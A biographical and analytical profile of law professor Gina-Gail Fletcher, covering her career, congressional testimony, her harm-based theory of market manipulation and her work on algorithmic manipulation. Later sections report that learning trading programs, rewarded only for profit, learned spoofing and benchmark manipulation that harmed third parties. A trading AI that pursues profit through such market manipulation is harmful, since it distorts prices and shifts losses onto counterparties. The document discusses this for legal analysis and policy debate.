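# Gina-Gail S. Fletcher: career and writing on market manipulation, trading algorithms and AI

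## Career: from corporate practice to Indiana and Duke

Gina-Gail S. Fletcher is a professor of law at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. She studies derivatives, market manipulation and financial market regulation. Since 2021 she has also written about trading algorithms and artificial intelligence in finance. Before Duke she practised corporate law in Washington and taught at Cornell and Indiana. She has advised US market regulators and testified before both chambers of Congress.

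Fletcher came to AI through an older legal problem, the difficulty of proving intent in market manipulation cases. Under US law, a trader who distorts a price is usually liable only if someone can prove the trader's state of mind. In a 2018 article, she argued for judging manipulation by the harm it does to the market instead. Trading algorithms, which are programs that decide on, place or cancel orders, make the problem worse because a program has no state of mind. She addressed this in a 2021 article and took up accountability for AI in finance more broadly in a 2022 article. Her interest in derivatives goes back further, to the 2008 financial crisis.

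### Derivatives, regulators and manipulation

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a commodity or a loan. A call option, for example, gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. If a share trades at $20, an option to buy it at $25 might cost $1. If the share is at $40 when the option expires, the option is worth $15, fifteen times what its buyer paid, while someone who bought the share has doubled their money. If the share is at $24, the buyer of the share has gained $4 and the buyer of the option has lost the full $1. Someone with a large position in such options has a strong reason to push the share price, which is partly why a scholar of derivatives ends up writing about manipulation.

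Two federal agencies share the regulation of US financial markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most derivatives, including futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The SEC also regulates some derivatives, such as options on a single company's shares. Brokerage firms also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC.

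Market manipulation is conduct that US law forbids because it distorts the price of, or trading in, a financial asset. This is a working definition, since Congress never defined the term in the securities statutes. Fletcher (2021) explained to a Senate committee in *Who Wins on Wall Street* that the statutes and rules prohibit particular practices, such as fictitious trades, while courts have looked for wilful misconduct, fraud or an artificial price, meaning one that does not reflect the ordinary forces of supply and demand. She cited a federal court's guess, in a soybean futures case, that Congress left the term undefined because clever manipulators would find ways around any list of banned practices.

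Scienter is the guilty state of mind, either intent or in some cases recklessness, that a regulator or private plaintiff has to prove. Two funds might each sell a million shares in the last minutes of the trading day, one because it needs cash and the other because it holds a derivative that pays out if the share closes low. Their orders may be identical, in which case only the purpose of each sale makes one lawful and the other unlawful.

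### Education and practice

Fletcher majored in political science and in Spanish language and literature at Mount Holyoke College. She then went to Cornell Law School, where she joined the *Cornell Law Review* and earned her J.D. in 2009. She had planned to become a litigator. According to a profile in Duke Law's *Faculty Focus* from around the time of her appointment there, she gave up that plan after an unhappy summer of litigation work, and a mentor steered her towards business classes. She expected them to be dull, but a summer in a corporate department changed her mind.

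In 2009 Fletcher became an associate in the Washington office of the law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher, where she worked on securities regulation, mergers and acquisitions, banking and corporate governance. Within about a year of leaving law school, she helped draft parts of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, which became law in July 2010. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, strengthened protections for whistleblowers, restricted speculative trading by banks and imposed new rules on derivatives.

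Fletcher traces her research to that work. She told Duke Law that it was how she learned what derivatives were, how the government regulated them and what part they had played in the crisis. It also introduced her to the CFTC, an agency she considers important and "often overshadowed by the SEC".

While at Indiana, Fletcher wrote "Benchmark Regulation" for the *Iowa Law Review*. In 2019 the *New York University Law Review* published her article on whether engineered credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out if a borrower defaults, are innovative or manipulative. In a 2020 essay, "Foreign Corruption as Market Manipulation", she considered what would follow if the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) began to prosecute foreign bribery. One likely effect was more compliance work for firms that trade commodities and derivatives. In another 2020 article, on the macroeconomic consequences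 of manipulation, she argued that the damage spreads well beyond the cheated counterparty, because manipulation leaves assets mispriced and markets more volatile and less able to absorb a shock.

### Teaching at Cornell, Indiana and Duke

Fletcher began her academic career as a visiting assistant professor at Cornell, where she taught Business Organizations and Corporate Governance. In 2014 she moved to the Indiana University Maurer School of Law, where she rose to associate professor. Her courses there included Corporations, Business Planning and Financial Regulation. *Gina-Gail Fletcher*, a short biography from the Cato Institute, also lists Venture Capital Financing. Indiana gave her its Trustees' Teaching Award in 2016.

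She taught Business Associations, the basic course on the law of companies and partnerships, as a visitor at Duke in autumn 2019. Her students told the school they wanted her back, according to Curtis Bradley, the professor who chaired the selection committee. She joined the faculty permanently as a professor of law on 1 July 2020. She also holds a courtesy appointment in finance at Duke's Fuqua School of Business, according to the school's *Gina-Gail Fletcher* page.

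Fletcher uses what she calls a "soft Socratic method", her version of the traditional law school practice of questioning individual students about a case, often without warning. She doesn't assume that students have a business background, having had none herself when she started, and she often stops to check that the class is following. She wants students to learn what a rule means, how it works in practice and whom it affects.

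In the spring of 2020, her last semester at Indiana, Fletcher taught a seminar on the 2008 crisis and the regulation that followed it. When the pandemic arrived halfway through, she had the class read current documents on the coronavirus rescue and compare it with the earlier bailout. She hoped to offer the seminar at Duke. In *Sophistication or Discrimination*, her 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, she said she taught complex financial instruments and market regulation at Duke.

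Fletcher has also written on subjects other than markets. Duke University's list of her publications includes two articles on race and corporations, "Equality Metrics" (*Yale Law Journal Forum*, 2021) and "Corporate Racial Responsibility" (*Columbia Law Review*, 2024).

### Advisory roles

On 1 June 2022 the SEC (2022) named Fletcher to its Investor Advisory Committee for a four-year term, one of eight new members. The committee advises the agency on its priorities and on ways to protect investors. The Dodd-Frank Act, which she had worked on as a young associate, created the committee. During her term it took up several subjects close to her own, including complex products held by people who trade without an adviser (June 2024), small investors' access to private markets (September 2025) and companies' disclosure of how AI affects their operations (December 2025).

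That appointment has expired. The SEC (2026) announced four new committee members on 1 June, and its *Investor Advisory Committee* page, last reviewed on 16 June, lists nobody from Duke. Fletcher also sat on FINRA's Investor Issues Committee, a group of academics, consumer advocates, former regulators and others who comment on proposed rules from the investor's side. FINRA's *Advisory Committees* does not list her as a member as of 4 June 2026. Her biographies at the Fuqua School of Business and the American Law Institute still describe both seats as current.

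Fletcher has a newer post on FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which hears appeals in the organisation's disciplinary cases. FINRA's *NAC Committee Members*, updated in February 2026, lists her as a member. Council appointments run for four years, and she was not one of the three people appointed to start in January 2026 (FINRA, 2025), so she must have joined before then.

Fletcher is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, according to the institute's *Gina-Gail Fletcher*. The institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law. In 2023 she was on the board of the Healthy Markets Association, which campaigns on market fairness and whose letters and reports she cites in her testimony. She had earlier served on the Regenerative Crisis Response Committee, which sought changes in fiscal, monetary and regulatory policy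 to help reach carbon neutrality by 2050.

### Testimony to Congress

Fletcher appeared before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs on 9 March 2021 to discuss GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops whose share price had risen by 1,500% within weeks, crashed and then spiked again. Small investors, many of whom had found each other on Reddit, had bought the shares against hedge funds that were betting that the price would fall.

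Fletcher would not say whether anyone had manipulated the price, because investigations were still under way. She advised Congress to widen the SEC's powers so that traders can be held accountable for extreme price distortion even where nobody has committed explicit fraud. She argued that people who use social media to persuade others to buy should face consequences if the price loses all connection with the company's business. This applies her 2018 argument to a new case, but someone would have to decide what price the business justifies. She conceded in the same statement that one person may see manipulation where another sees exuberance.

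She also wanted the SEC to act sooner. The agency had announced that it was monitoring GameStop and then did nothing while some brokers halted trading and others continued. She argued that punishing people afterwards made sense in slower markets, but that the SEC now needs safeguards in place beforehand because a crowd can move a price so fast.

Much of the rest of her statement dealt with payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays a commission-free broker for sending it customers' orders. Robinhood, the app many GameStop buyers used, earned over half its revenue this way. Fletcher thought the practice plainly conflicted with the broker's duty to get customers the best terms. Its defenders say customers receive "price improvement", a better price than the exchanges were quoting, but the SEC's measure ignored quotes for fewer than 100 shares, even when those were the best on offer.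 She cited work by Robert Bartlett and Justin McCrary on GameStop trades in January 2021, in which the estimated improvement fell by half when they included these small quotes from just one exchange, Nasdaq.

She asked the SEC to correct the measure and require fuller disclosure, and asked Congress to look into a ban, which Britain and Australia already had. She was just as wary of what the new apps let beginners buy. She urged Congress and the regulators to reconsider how easily small investors could trade options or borrow to trade, but she did not want to shut them out of the stock market. She thought brokers and clearinghouses, the firms that stand behind trades until they settle, should prepare better for volatility so that nobody has to suspend customers' trading during it.

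Her second appearance was on 8 February 2023, before the House Financial Services Committee's Subcommittee on Capital Markets. The hearing was about who may invest in private companies and funds, which do not have to publish the information that public companies must. US rules largely reserve these investments for "accredited investors", people and institutions who qualify by wealth or financial sophistication. *Sophistication or Discrimination* (2023), the committee's memo for the hearing, described the definition as unfair to the non-wealthy in its full title and gave the hearing's purpose as examining policies to expand access. Crowdfund Insider's *House Capital Markets Subcommittee Hearing Looks to Expand Definition* described Fletcher as the "lone voice" on the other side.

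Jennifer Schulp of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued the opposing case. She said that about 90% of American households cannot take part in a market much larger than the public one, and that it is paternalistic for the SEC to decide who may invest where. She added that wealth is a poor proxy for sophistication. Fletcher agreed about wealth but drew the opposite conclusion. Some of the best-known venture investors in the world had relied on unreliable accounts when they put money into FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. If they could not protect themselves without proper disclosure, she reasoned, ordinary savers would do worse. Savers would also be offered worse investments, since a company that turns to small investors has probably already failed to raise money from large ones.

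Schulp's objection to paternalism still applies, but Fletcher proposed more than keeping people out of private markets. She asked Congress to rebuild the public markets, partly by making companies with thousands of shareholders publish basic information even when those shareholders hold through intermediaries and so count as only a few on paper. She wanted any company selling securities privately to be required to give all its investors the same essential facts at the same time, and she wanted the SEC to demand audits, due diligence and fair valuations from private funds. She also asked Congress not to expose employees to further abuses in private markets, because they may feel pressure to accept their employer's shares instead of cash and may then be unable to sell them.

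## Judging manipulation by harm instead of intent

Most market manipulation involves a lie. A trader spreads a false rumour or reports sales that never took place, and the price moves because other people believe the lie. "Legitimate Yet Manipulative", which Fletcher published in the *Duke Law Journal* in 2018, is about schemes that involve no lie. In open-market manipulation, a trader makes only real trades on a public exchange with willing counterparties, and each trade would be lawful on its own.

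The usual explanation for how such trades could be unlawful is that a market price can affect more than the trade that produced it. The final price of a natural gas future, for example, also determines what many other contracts pay. A trader who holds enough of those contracts can profit by dumping futures in the last few minutes of trading so that the price falls. The trader loses money on the futures but gains more on the other contracts. Lawyers would call the resulting price artificial, but that label is hard to apply because any large sale pushes a price down and is itself part of supply.

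### Intent, and what Fletcher would add to it

The SEC and the CFTC treat a genuine trade as manipulative if the trader intends to manipulate the market with it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 partly supports this view. It forbids a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or affects its price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) pointed out in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that almost any trading strategy fits the first half of that rule, so whether a strategy is legal depends on the vague word "purpose". In 2007 a federal court in New York held, in *SEC v. Masri*, that an open-market trade can be manipulation if the investor meant to affect the price artificially and had no legitimate economic reason to trade. Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether trading alone can ever be manipulation.

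Fletcher agrees with the agencies that real trades can manipulate a market, but she argues that intent is a poor way to identify the ones that do. Two traders who do the same thing may get different treatment, and neither can tell beforehand which trades are illegal. Intent is also hard to prove. According to a summary of an earlier version of her article by CAIA, an association for investment professionals, traders who leave no incriminating messages can usually supply an innocent explanation afterwards, and regulators who look only at intent will spend money pursuing schemes that failed and hurt nobody.

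Fletcher's main objection is that the agencies treat bad intent as if it were harm. In her summary of *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, she wrote that the agencies' theory never explains how the trades harm the market. She thinks courts have noticed this gap and become less willing to convict without "something more".

Fletcher would require proof of harm in addition to intent. In her own summary, she asks courts to consider the trader's intent and the effect of the trades together. This is more cautious than the label "harm-based", which suggests that she would drop intent altogether, and CAIA's description of her proposal as a replacement.

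She recognises two kinds of harm. The first is to efficiency, meaning the market's ability to arrive at an accurate price. She takes three warning signs from earlier cases: one trader dominates the market, prices swing sharply, or the market is illiquid, meaning few people are trading and even a modest order moves the price. Any of these should lead the regulator to investigate further or run a statistical analysis of the price, but none of them proves manipulation.

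The second kind is harm to integrity, by which Fletcher means fairness. She defines a fair market as one without unjust transfers of wealth, where both sides of a trade have a comparable chance of gain or loss. A trader damages integrity by creating conditions that improperly reduce the other side's chances. She argues that open-market trades should count as manipulative only if they impede efficiency and undermine integrity. But she also calls integrity a separate basis for liability, so it is not quite clear whether a regulator would have to prove both.

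### Amaranth: selling into the close

Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund whose head gas trader was Brian Hunter, traded natural gas futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). On the day a future expired, NYMEX set its final "settlement price" by averaging the prices of trades made in the last half hour, with larger trades counting for more. Amaranth also held swaps, separate contracts whose payout depended on the same settlement price.

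In its *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalties* (2007), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate wholesale gas sales, reconstructed how the fund Amaranth traded on 24 February 2006. Amaranth began the day short 1,729 futures for March delivery, meaning it had sold that many more than it had bought. It could have closed its position by buying 1,729, but it bought more than 4,800. That left it with 3,111 to sell, and it sent its broker six orders to sell them between 2:00 and 2:28 p.m. The price fell from about $7.40 to about $7.10 in roughly the first eight minutes.

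Each futures contract covered 10,000 units of gas (one unit is a million British thermal units), so every ten-cent drop in the settlement price cost Amaranth $1,000 per contract, or about $3.1 million on 3,111 contracts. But the fund was also short at least 12,000 swaps, which gained when the settlement price fell. If each swap covered as much gas as a futures contract, a ten-cent drop earned the fund at least $12 million on the swaps.

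Hunter had told a colleague by instant message that he needed the March contracts "to get smashed" at settlement. He told a trader at another firm, who was astonished at how much he still had to sell, that it was a "bit of an experiment mainly". Amaranth did something similar on 26 April, when it was short more than 19,000 swaps. NYMEX calculated that the fund had sold 99% of its contracts that day in the last four minutes of trading and 75% in the last minute.

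Under an intent test, the messages are the main evidence. The swaps provide a motive, and it is hard to see why a fund that wanted to close its position would first build a bigger one in the opposite direction. The CFTC charged Amaranth and Hunter with *attempted* manipulation, which required it to show only an intent to affect the price and some act towards doing so. The defendants argued that, without fraud, their trading was ordinary speculation. In May 2008 the court refused to dismiss the case and held that the CFTC did not have to show that the scheme would have worked.

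Under a harm test, a court would ask what the settlement price would have been without the sales, and who lost money because of the difference. Amaranth's trading fits all three of Fletcher's warning signs, because one seller sold heavily into a thinning market as the price dropped. FERC preliminarily estimated more than $59 million in unjust profits from that February day, the April day and a third day in March.

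According to CAIA, Fletcher praised the CFTC and the court for looking beyond Hunter's messages to the disruption his orders caused, though she thought both could have been clearer about it. That is generous to the court, whose 2008 ruling was based on intent. The CFTC's case ended before any trial on how far the sales had moved the price. The Amaranth companies paid $7.5 million, according to the CFTC's *Amaranth Entities Ordered to Pay a $7.5 Million Civil Fine* (2009). Hunter later agreed to a $750,000 penalty and permanent limits on his trading, Investment Executive reported. On the known facts, Amaranth would probably have lost whether judged by intent or by harm.

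### DRW: bidding up a contract that was too cheap

DRW Investments, a Chicago trading firm founded by Don Wilson, is the more difficult case. In 2010 and 2011 it built up a position in a new interest rate future. DRW's side of the contract paid a fixed rate and gained when market rates rose. Every day the clearing house, which stood between the two sides, moved cash from the side that had lost to the side that had gained. DRW noticed that this favoured its side, because it received cash when it could invest at high rates and paid out when it could borrow at low rates. It concluded that the contract was worth more than the ordinary swaps that the clearing house used to value it.

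DRW therefore placed bids above that value in the minutes before the clearing house fixed each day's settlement price. Anyone could accept the bids. Hardly anyone traded the contract, so the bids often raised the settlement price, and DRW's counterparties had to pay DRW more. The CFTC sued in 2013, alleging that DRW had done this on at least 118 days in 2011 and made at least $20 million.

In September 2016, the court rejected the standard that intent to move the price is enough to prove manipulation. DRW would have been in serious trouble under that standard, because it plainly expected its bids to move the price. Mondaq's *District Court Judge Rejects CFTC Manipulative Intent Standard* cites a danger raised by outside parties who filed a brief in the case. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, intend to affect the price every time they improve a quote. Requiring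 proof of an artificial price protects them from being treated as manipulators for doing so.

The older commodities law makes manipulation hard to prove. *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, a commentary published on New York University's website, lists four things that must be shown: the defendant could influence prices, an artificial price existed, the defendant caused it, and the defendant specifically intended to cause it. One CFTC commissioner, quoted in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021), counted only one successful manipulation prosecution in 35 years.

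The court ruled for DRW on 30 November 2018. The CFTC had not proved that the settlement prices were artificial, and it could not prove this by pointing to DRW's motives. "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties," the judge wrote. Fletcher called the opinion scathing and took it as further evidence for her argument, because the agency had lost for lack of any proof that the bids damaged the market.

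Her own test gives a less clear result. It favors DRW on efficiency, because the evidence the court accepted suggested that the contract had been underpriced, in which case the bids made its price more accurate. But at least two of the three warning signs were present, because the market was illiquid and DRW dominated the bidding. Integrity is harder to judge. The counterparties paid more because of the bids, but whether that was unjust depends on whether DRW was entitled to bid what it thought the contract was worth, which is roughly the question the court had to answer without her test.

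DRW also shows that much of her proposal was already law. A regulator alleging completed manipulation under the older commodities statute must prove an artificial price, which is very close to proving harm to efficiency. Her test would change more in securities cases and in attempted manipulation cases such as Amaranth, where intent and an act were enough.

### Two objections

Some scholars doubt that open-market manipulation is worth prohibiting. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation, partly because they thought manipulative trading would rarely pay. A trader who buys heavily pushes the price up and pays more for each successive share. Selling then pushes the price back down, so the trader receives less for each one. Unless buying moves the price more than selling does, the trader can at best break even before costs.

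In the article, Fletcher answers with four cases in which she argues that traders distorted markets through real trades. Amaranth is her strongest example because the argument about self-defeating trades fails there. Fox and colleagues distinguish "naked" open-market manipulation, in which the trader has to profit from the trades themselves, from manipulation "with an external interest", in which the profit comes from somewhere else. FERC acknowledged that Amaranth's futures sales were self-defeating on their own, but the swaps gave Amaranth an external interest. The market's ability to correct a false price also matters little here, because NYMEX based the settlement price on the half hour before expiry, and the swaps paid out on that price whatever happened to gas prices afterwards.

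In *Benchmark Manipulation*, Andrew Verstein made a related reply to the sceptics. He noted that they argue about prices, while modern manipulators target benchmarks, the published figures that summarise prices and are used in other contracts. Together, these answers are convincing for schemes with an outside bet, but much less so for naked manipulation, which involves no such bet.

The other worry is that a test based on harm will punish people for trading aggressively. Suppose a fund in financial trouble has to sell 3,000 gas contracts before they expire. It may dominate the last few minutes of trading and push the price down by 30 cents, as Amaranth did. If harm alone decided the case, the fund's only defence would be that a forced sale is an ordinary part of supply. Under the version in Fletcher's summary, it would have a better defence, which is that it never meant to distort the price.

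Her approach therefore still requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish. She expects it to help regulators win more open-market cases, but it requires them to prove harm as well, without removing anything they already have to prove. It is hard to see how that would help them win, unless evidence of harm makes judges more willing to infer intent. The stronger argument for her approach is that regulators would bring better cases and would not pursue traders whose schemes failed. Even that has a drawback, because a manipulator who fails through bad luck may succeed the next time.

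Fairness is the weakest part of the test. Fox and colleagues criticize many definitions of manipulation for condemning the conduct without saying what is wrong with it. The same criticism could apply to Fletcher's references to "unjust" transfers and to traders who "improperly" reduce the other side's chances. Fox and colleagues argue that efficiency is reason enough to prohibit manipulation, because it typically makes prices less accurate and trading more expensive. A court that accepted this argument could avoid deciding what is fair, but it might then have little to offer a counterparty who lost money while the price stayed roughly accurate.

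### Benchmarks, bribes and paid defaults

Fletcher was concerned with damage to markets before the 2018 article, in her work on benchmarks such as LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow from one another. A bank could shift LIBOR by submitting a false estimate, without trading. Fletcher (2016), in *Benchmark Regulation in the U.S.*, stressed how far such a change can spread, since benchmarks affect oil prices, consumer interest rates and trillions of dollars' worth of derivatives. In the full article, *Benchmark Regulation*, Fletcher (2017) argued that benchmark manipulation differs enough from traditional manipulation that regulators cannot deal with it just by punishing people afterwards. She proposed rules to detect it early and reduce the opportunities for it.

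The market-wide damage that Fletcher described in *Macroeconomic Consequences of Market Manipulation* (2020) is a good reason to have laws against manipulation, but it is less useful in deciding a case, because nobody could measure, for example, what Amaranth's half hour of selling did to the wider economy.

Her essay "Foreign Corruption as Market Manipulation", also from 2020, responded to the CFTC's 2019 announcement that it would pursue foreign bribery connected with the markets it regulates. The theory is that a bribe can distort a commodity price just as a trade can, for instance when a trading company pays officials at a state oil producer for favourable treatment. The CFTC brought its first such case in December 2020, against the oil trader Vitol.

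*Engineered Credit Default Swaps* (Fletcher, 2019) describes the most awkward case for existing law. Usually the buyer of a credit default swap pays the seller a regular premium, and both sides wait to see whether the borrower defaults. In an engineered swap, one side pays the borrower to produce the result that side wants.

Suppose a fund pays $5 million for swaps on $100 million of a struggling housebuilder's debt. If the builder defaults and its bonds are then worth 60 cents on the dollar, the seller owes the fund $40 million. The fund offers the builder a cheap loan, worth $10 million to the builder, on condition that it skips a $1 million interest payment to one of its own subsidiaries. The builder can easily afford the payment but misses it, which counts as a default. After the premium and the cost of the loan, the fund has made $25 million. A very similar deal took place in 2018, when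 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, gave the American housebuilder Hovnanian cheap financing under terms that included a missed payment to a Hovnanian affiliate. A seller of swaps can also do the reverse and pay a borrower to stay out of default.

Nobody in the example lies, and the swap contract does not forbid the deal. In June 2019, as Fletcher noted, the SEC, the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority jointly condemned such strategies, but their statement did not make the strategies illegal. Fletcher concluded that they sit in a legal "gray space" that current law, the industry's own standards and market discipline all fail to address adequately. Her proposed remedies included modernising the law of manipulation. Intent is easy to show here because the fund wrote its purpose into the loan, but a court would struggle to find an artificial price because the default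 really happened. The harm is that the price of a swap no longer reflects how likely the borrower is to run out of money.

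## Trading algorithms and the problem of proving intent

In 2018 Fletcher wanted courts to consider harm as well as intent. Fletcher went further in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (*Vanderbilt Law Review*, 2021), arguing that liability should no longer depend on intent when a trading algorithm causes the harm. Algorithmic manipulation is market manipulation through or by a trading algorithm.

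Older algorithms follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as to buy 100 shares whenever the price drops 1% below its average for the past ten minutes. Newer algorithms learn from data. The developer chooses a goal, such as profit, and a method of learning, and the program adjusts its trading according to the results. The developer may be unable to explain why the program placed a particular order, a difficulty known as the black box problem.

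### Why algorithms weaken deterrence

Fletcher's argument rests on deterrence, which depends on punishment being likely. Suppose a scheme earns $1 million and carries a $10 million penalty. A trader who sees a 20% chance of punishment faces an expected penalty of $2 million and has good reason to avoid the scheme. If an algorithm cuts that chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $500,000, which is less than the scheme earns.

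Fletcher thinks algorithms make manipulation harder to punish because of how the law defines the offence. A regulator has to prove scienter, which an algorithm cannot legally form. The regulator must therefore prove the intent of a person behind the program, which Fletcher considers close to impossible "in all but the most egregious cases". This gives people who want to manipulate a market a reason to use an algorithm. She also thinks algorithmic manipulation could do more harm than ordinary manipulation. She points to "mini-flash crashes", sudden collapses in price that people have linked to manipulation, and to the risk that the damage spreads through the financial system.

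A regulator could try to make up for rare punishment with larger fines. In the example, a $40 million penalty would restore the original deterrent. But fines for manipulation can already be very large, and a fine that few firms expect to pay may do little to change their behavior.

The argument covers both people who intend to manipulate the market and use a program to hide it, and people who want a profitable program and have no idea that it will manipulate anything. Only the first group is exploiting a gap in the law. The second group may be careless, and the law could give them a reason to take more care, but that is a different aim from catching concealed wrongdoers and may call for a different rule.

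### Spoofing by hand, by code and by learning

Spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, illustrates the difficulty of proving intent. Suppose a trader wants to sell 20 oil futures, each covering 1,000 barrels, and the best bid is $70.00 a barrel. She places orders to buy 500 contracts just below that price. Other traders take this for heavy demand and raise their bids to $70.03. She sells her 20 contracts at the higher price and cancels the 500. She makes an extra three cents a barrel on 20,000 barrels, or $600, and can do this repeatedly during the day.

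The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing in the futures markets and defined it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A regulator does not have to show that the price became artificial. But honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices change. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024), regulators have to process millions of records a day to find orders that were not genuine. They do win cases. J.P. Morgan had to pay $920 million in 2020 over spoofing that involved Treasury futures.

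If the trader works by hand, the evidence of intent is her messages and trading pattern. If she always cancels her large buy orders just after making a small sale, the pattern is hard to explain innocently.

If she has someone write a program to do the same thing, the law still works reasonably well, because she has put her intention into the instructions. In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing with software he had commissioned. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. A programmer's own intent can be harder to prove, because he may not know what the user means to do with the program. Prosecutors failed to convict Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on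 the other charges, and the government dropped the case.

Suppose a firm builds a program that learns, and trains it only to make money. During training, the program tries many combinations of orders. Sales that follow large bids earn slightly more if the program cancels the bids before anyone accepts them, so it places and cancels such bids more and more often. The program has learned the trader's scheme, but nobody at the firm asked for it, and possibly no message or line of code describes it.

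An algorithm can learn to spoof for reasons unrelated to dishonesty. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) used a mathematical model of an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, to work out when this would happen. In their model, the best strategy involved spoofing more often when the market maker was more willing to bear the risk of holding an inventory. A firm might raise its tolerance for that risk for ordinary business reasons and get more spoofing as a result.

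A firm's legal position changes once someone there notices what its program is doing. A compliance officer who sees the program cancel 500 contracts after every sale, and leaves it running, knows what it does. In a securities case, a court might treat that as recklessness, which is sometimes enough for scienter. A futures case would be harder to prove, since the CFTC said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough for spoofing. The gap Fletcher describes is therefore widest before anyone at the firm has noticed the pattern, so a firm has some reason not to look for it.

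### Algorithms that learned to move a benchmark

When Fletcher wrote, it was unclear how soon such programs would become a practical problem. Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at Michigan, studied this in simulated markets with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They trained trading programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring higher numerical rewards.

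Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, described how the learning algorithm traded in a market organised like a modern stock exchange, alongside simulated traders who had their own reasons to buy and sell. Some versions also had a market maker. The algorithm held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price of trades in that market. The researchers rewarded it only for profit.

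A volume-weighted average price gives larger trades more weight. Suppose the algorithm's owner has agreed to sell 100,000 shares to an acquirer at that average for the day. Other traders exchange 8,000 shares at $10.00. The algorithm buys 2,000 at an average of $10.50, which raises the day's average to $10.10. If the price then returns to $10.00, the owner loses $1,000 on the shares the algorithm bought but receives an extra $10,000 from the acquirer.

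The algorithms in the experiment learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark and earned them more on the contract than they lost in the market. Amaranth did essentially the same with natural gas. Rauterberg thinks a person who traded that way on purpose would plausibly have committed manipulation.

The researchers got this result with two training methods. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each action in a fixed set, given the situation. Deep deterministic policy gradient lets the program choose from a continuous range of actions, while a second component, the critic, learns to estimate their value. Because the team developed the two algorithms independently, Rauterberg counts them as two separate proofs that a program can learn to manipulate a benchmark by itself.

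The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in a real market. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, a technical paper on the same problem, the background traders followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, so they did not learn or try to outwit anyone. Real traders might spot the pattern and trade against it. The researchers also gave the algorithm the contract and let it trade in the market that determined the contract's value. A firm that did the same would have created an obvious incentive to manipulate that market, and could probably have foreseen the result even without intending it.

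The manipulator traded at a loss, so the other traders in the market tended to gain from its presence. Rauterberg points out that they would have no reason to report it unless they also held benchmark contracts. The main losers were third parties with contracts tied to the benchmark. This matters for Fletcher's proposal because a court that measured harm only among the people trading in the market could conclude that the manipulator had benefited them. A workable harm test would have to count losses on contracts outside that market.

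### Liability without scienter

Fletcher proposes to "eschew the scienter requirement" and look at the harm the algorithm does to the market. In her abstract, she states this as a principle and does not specify important details: who would be liable, how much harm would be enough and what defences a firm would have.

The defendant could be the firm that runs the algorithm, the developer who sold it, or the employee who chose its settings. The firm is the natural choice because it takes the profits and can switch the algorithm off. But if the developer alone knows how the algorithm was trained, making only the firm pay may do little to improve it.

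Fletcher's 2018 article provides a starting point for defining the harm, which it describes as damage to the market's efficiency and integrity. That article made harm an additional requirement, whereas a test without intent would have to use harm to distinguish manipulation from everything else that moves a price. Dolgopolov (2021) also treats an effect on prices, artificial pricing based on market activity, as the essence of manipulation. But an artificial price is hard to prove, as the CFTC found when it lost to DRW.

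A harm test could make some cases harder to win. A regulator can now punish spoofing without proving any effect on the price. Under a harm test, it would need to show that a few seconds of false orders moved the market while hundreds of other programs were trading. Rauterberg mentions causal impact, along with intent, as difficult to establish for certain algorithms. Fletcher wants punishment to be more certain, but dropping scienter will achieve that only where harm is easier to prove than intent. Harm seems likely to be easier to prove in a benchmark scheme with a large contract on the other side, but this is less likely for spoofing.

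A test based on harm alone carries the opposite risk of catching too much. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Prices of many shares jumped and Knight lost more than $460 million. The software plainly harmed the market, so Knight would presumably count as a manipulator under such a test, but hardly anyone would call the episode manipulation, and Knight was the chief victim. The SEC dealt with it through a rule that requires brokers with direct access to the market to have adequate risk controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

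A fund that has to sell a large position quickly would face the same problem. If it sold through an algorithm, as most large funds would, it could no longer defend itself by saying it never meant to distort the price, though someone selling by hand still could. It would be odd for the legality of a sale to depend on whether a person or a program sent the orders, unless the algorithm makes the damage worse.

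Fletcher also disagrees with scholars and policymakers who see transparency as the main solution. The spoofing example gives her view some support. The code of a preset program may contain an instruction to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, which is good evidence of its author's intent. The code of a learning program mainly shows its goal and how it learns. Its strategy is in a large set of numbers that it adjusted during training, and an investigator may learn very little from them.

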